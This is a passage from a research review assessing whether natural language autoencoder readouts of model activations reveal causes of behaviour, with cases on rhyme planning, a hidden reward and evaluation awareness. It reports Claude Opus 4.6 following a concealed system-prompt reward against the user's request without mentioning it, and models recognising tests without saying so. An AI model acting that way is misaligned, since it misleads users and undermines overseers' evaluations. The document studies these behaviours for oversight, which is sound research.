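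The state at the line break can therefore influence how the line ends, but it is less clear that it is a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply have made the words "mouse" and "house" more likely, since the edited readout contained them. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the steered model did not carry out a new plan to rhyme.

They also tried replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited readout. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where the earlier work had located the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 may mean that the NLA reads the wrong layer, that the plan is spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

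In the other case, the user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, includes a line of code that rewards even numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Without the code, it always gives an odd one. The reward for even numbers does appear in readouts.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five readouts of the same activation and averaged the differences. They added this average at a single token, the closing bracket of the tag around the code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

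This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit doesn't introduce the new answer. The model has to combine the altered information with other parts of the prompt to get from a penalty to an odd number. The token also comes before the user's request, so the state there can't be the model's choice of number.

However, the model also gives an odd number when it has no information about a reward. A vector that erased the reward would therefore have had the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. A random vector is unlikely to erase that information, so using one as a control doesn't rule this out. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and on numerical details of the computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

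### Does the added vector act like an instruction?

Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the reward experiment shows a causal connection but give it a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. The original state might then be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since the same steering would shift all of these in the same direction.

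Panzeri and colleagues had a similar worry about imposing artificial patterns of activity on animals' brains. The objection is correct about steering by itself, because we also have to remove the original state to learn what it was doing.

If the vector works like an instruction, it should also work where nobody has read the model's state. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Vitenko took one of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to a maths problem and edited readouts at 35 points where the model was about to question its own work. Each edit replaced the readout's prediction of the next words with a fixed passage about continuing the solution. Vitenko averaged the differences into one vector and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On 1,319 school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

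A general instruction to carry on would have a similar effect. A more direct check would have been to test whether hand-written text worked as well without the readouts, but Vitenko did not do this. Another result fits the instruction reading less well. Vitenko also edited the readouts to predict doubt, but the resulting vector did not make the model express doubt more often, so a vector doesn't always have the effect its text describes.

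### The rigged tool and the Russian reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked two other cases without editing readouts. In one, the rigged tool case, the readouts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had returned to its own early answer, 491.

The researchers compared this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph supported the account and included a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model was still reading the problem.

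The graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer, so the agreement between them is good evidence for the early answer. But the graph only estimates the effect of a change that nobody made. Šekrst and Geld describe a case where researchers did make such a change. A graph indicated that a feature for Texas helps Claude Haiku 3.5 name Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test here would be to replace the early 491 with another number and see whether the model reports that number.

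In the other case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared in the readouts before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. References to that language appeared in the readouts well before the model used it, and references to other foreign languages were rare.

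In the readouts, the model appeared fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

The discovery explains where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't confirm everything in the readouts. Such data could teach a model to infer the user's native language and reply in it, or to switch language when it detects traces of translation, without representing anything about the user. In both cases, the language of the reply would appear early in the activations. An experiment could distinguish the two by replacing the state at those tokens, then checking both the language of the reply and the model's answer when asked where the user comes from.

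Finding the right cause is also less impressive if one could have guessed it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For the switch of language, Claude Opus 4.1 included the correct cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For the rigged tool, both models guessed the correct cause first every time.

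An investigator might therefore have reached the same hypotheses without an NLA. But the two older models made their guesses with information about how the target had behaved. The verbalizer described the language the target would use before the target had used it, so its readouts weren't guesses of this kind.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to check because nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of 50 readouts from it. They then tried three ways of raising or lowering the model's suspicion:

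- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. For real coding sessions, the figure was 4%.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
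- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model doesn't express. They recommend using their measure of this awareness only for comparisons, and don't claim that a value of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure fell below the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

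Šekrst and Geld reply that the manipulations show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

This objection works well against the comparison with real use and against the rewritten prompts, since both change how artificial the prompts look. It works less well against steering, because the steering vector came from a statement about testing. But the steering result shows only that the verbalizer can report information about a test after researchers have added it, not what the same words mean when researchers haven't added that information.

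Some of the real conversations resembled safety tests because they contained harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, yet the measure stayed low. This partly separates awareness of being tested from features that often accompany it. However, the two coding sessions that the grader flagged were both about designing evaluations, so the readouts there may have picked up the topic of testing without the model suspecting a test.

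A more direct check would separate the model's awareness of being tested from the input's resemblance to a test. One input could be an exam question that a real user pastes in for homework help, which looks like a benchmark but isn't a test of the model. Another could be a natural-looking conversation that contains a credible note saying it is a test. If the readouts track awareness, they should mention a test more often for the conversation. Researchers would still have to show that the awareness affects what the model does, which none of the three manipulations was designed to measure.

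### Did the influence change the answer?

A model's activations can represent a hint even when the model would have given the same answer without it. To explain why the model gave that answer, an investigator needs to determine whether the hint changed it.

Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing built a test for this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They kept cases in which the model got the last question wrong, then removed the misleading mark and asked again. The mark had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge model estimated which kind of case it was from a readout at the last black square. The test used 438 cases of each kind, with questions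 of similar difficulty.

The score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Better training methods, such as giving the verbalizer activations from several layers, raised most other scores but not this one.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose the model leans towards the right answer by an amount L, the hint pushes it away by an amount P, and the model answers wrongly when L − P is negative:

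| Lean towards the right answer (L) | Push from the hint (P) | L − P | Answer without the hint | Did the hint change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | Right | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | Wrong | No |

An activation that held only the total, −2, could not show whether the hint mattered. A verbalizer could in principle determine this if the activation held L and P separately.

After the early rounds, further training kept improving reconstruction but lowered two other scores: how often a readout named a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered immediately, and how well readouts revealed when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more. If so, more training on reconstruction could make readouts less useful for learning how a model reached an answer.

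In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked each model survey questions with and without an influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. An answer counted as changed only if it moved to the option the influence favoured. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to recover the facts of each trial from the words in the readout.

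On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.98 for which answer the model gave. For which option the influence favoured, it scored 0.81 and 0.92 in the cases where Sood could measure this. For whether the influence had changed the answer, it scored only about 0.6. Sood compared that last score with two others, one from a classifier that saw only the model's answer and one from a linear probe on the same activations:

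| Influence | Readout | Answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A survey result | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The readouts were no more useful than the answer. Sood concludes that the activations contained the missing information, especially in the survey trials, and that the verbalizer left it out.

The conclusion about the activations is doubtful, because the probe may have detected something simpler, such as whether the answer agreed with the survey. Suppose each question has four options and the survey favours each of them equally often. The model would then choose the favoured option anyway in 25 of every 100 trials. The survey changed Qwen's answer in another 23. A detector of agreement would flag all 23 changed answers and 25 of the 77 unchanged ones. Its score would be about 0.84, close to the probe's 0.859, without any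 information about what the model would otherwise have answered.

The readouts' low score has the same problem. The readouts often reveal both the favoured option and the answer, but a classifier that adds up weights for words can't easily check whether the two match. A fairer comparison would use only trials in which the model gave the favoured answer. Bazzani and Mossing's test comes closer, because the model is wrong in both kinds of case.

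Sood also tested whether training would reward a verbalizer for reporting the link. Sood added a sentence to each readout stating whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones. This fits Sood's explanation that training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning the link, though the reconstructor may also have failed to use these sentences because similar ones were rare in its training.

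Readouts on a different dataset scored much higher, at 0.83 to 0.92, for whether the answer had changed. But that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the trials shared much of their wording.

Sood decided against using a judge model after it failed a simple check. Sood planted the same unusual word in every readout from a changed answer. The judge was then shown pairs of readouts and asked to pick the one from the changed answer. It was right 43% of the time for the Qwen NLA and 70.5% for the Gemma NLA. Bazzani and Mossing did use a judge and gave it 48 labelled examples, which should help, but it may still have missed some of what the readouts contained.

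Hints and surveys are artificial, so Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in mostly real conversations. For each case, they edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misdescribed the output in 1 of 30.

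Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 with an NLA as well. Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The edit changed the behaviour in 479 of the cases examined more closely, but the causal link appeared in the readouts for only 3 of those 479.

In one case, an intervention showed that the readouts pointed to the wrong cause. Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user had not said which one. Gemma chose "xqc", which was the default setting of another tool in the prompt, and stopped choosing it when the researchers changed that default. The readouts described listing famous streamers. This was a sensible association, since xqc is famous, but it suggested that Gemma had thought of a well-known name.

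The study shows that current readouts add little to a careful reading of the conversation for working out what caused a behaviour. Other readouts might still help, since nobody knows how well these outcomes can be predicted without running the experiment.

### What a claim of use should pass

In the reward case, for example, a complete test would check both whether the activation at the closing bracket carries the information that even numbers earn a reward and whether the model gives an even number because of that information.

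**The state occurs naturally.** A reward for even numbers should appear in readouts of unaltered activations when the prompt offers one, but not when the prompt offers a reward for odd numbers or no reward. Any altered activation should also resemble those the model produces on real prompts.

**Removing the information changes the output.** A researcher can remove the information by replacing the activation with its average over prompts that reward even numbers and prompts that reward odd ones. The model should then give the odd number that the user asked for. If it doesn't, the researcher should repeat the removal at other tokens and layers, because the model may have stored the information there too.

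**Replacing it produces the specific output that the claim predicts.** The prediction should differ from the effect of removal. This requires a second request, in which the user asks for an even number:

| The user asks for | Reward left in place | Reward removed | Reward changed to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number | Even | Odd | Odd |
| An even number | Even | Even | Odd |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used only the request for an odd number, where removal and a penalty lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers when the request is for an even number, provided that the model is as willing to disobey the user to avoid a penalty as to earn a reward.

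**Matched control edits don't have the same effect.** The researcher could edit another part of the readout, such as a remark about the format of the code, and add a vector of the same length. The researcher could also build a vector from a hand-written sentence about penalties. If that vector works equally well, the steering shows what the model does with inserted content but doesn't support the readout.

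**Tests on other inputs favour the named content over its correlates.** The vector might simply push the model towards odd numbers. The researcher could check this by adding it to a prompt that rewards multiples of three. The model should avoid multiples of three if the vector turns a reward into a penalty, but give more odd numbers if the vector favours those.

None of the published cases includes all five parts:

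| Claim | Occurs naturally | Removal | Specific replacement | Matched controls | Correlates separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans to end the line with "rabbit" | Yes | No | About half the time | No | No |
| It gives an even number because of the reward | Yes | No | Partly, since odd is also the default | Random vector only | Partly |
| It answers 491 because it worked that out early | Yes | Estimated, not carried out | No | No | No |
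| It replies in Russian because it takes the user for a Russian speaker | Partly, since the state may be only the coming language | No | No | No | Only from the word "vodka" |
| It acts differently because it suspects a test | Partly, since the state may be something else | Not for behaviour | Not for behaviour | No | Partly |

"No" means the published case doesn't include that test, not that the claim failed it. The reward case comes closest to passing, but it is also the one the researchers had trouble reproducing.

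Šekrst and Geld propose automating part of such a test. A program would edit each clause that describes what a state does and mark the clause as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction changes, the program would steer the model with the difference and check the result. The program would also need a threshold for what counts as a change, because almost any edit will change the reconstruction slightly and the steering formula magnifies small changes. Researchers could set this threshold by measuring how far harmless paraphrases move the reconstruction.
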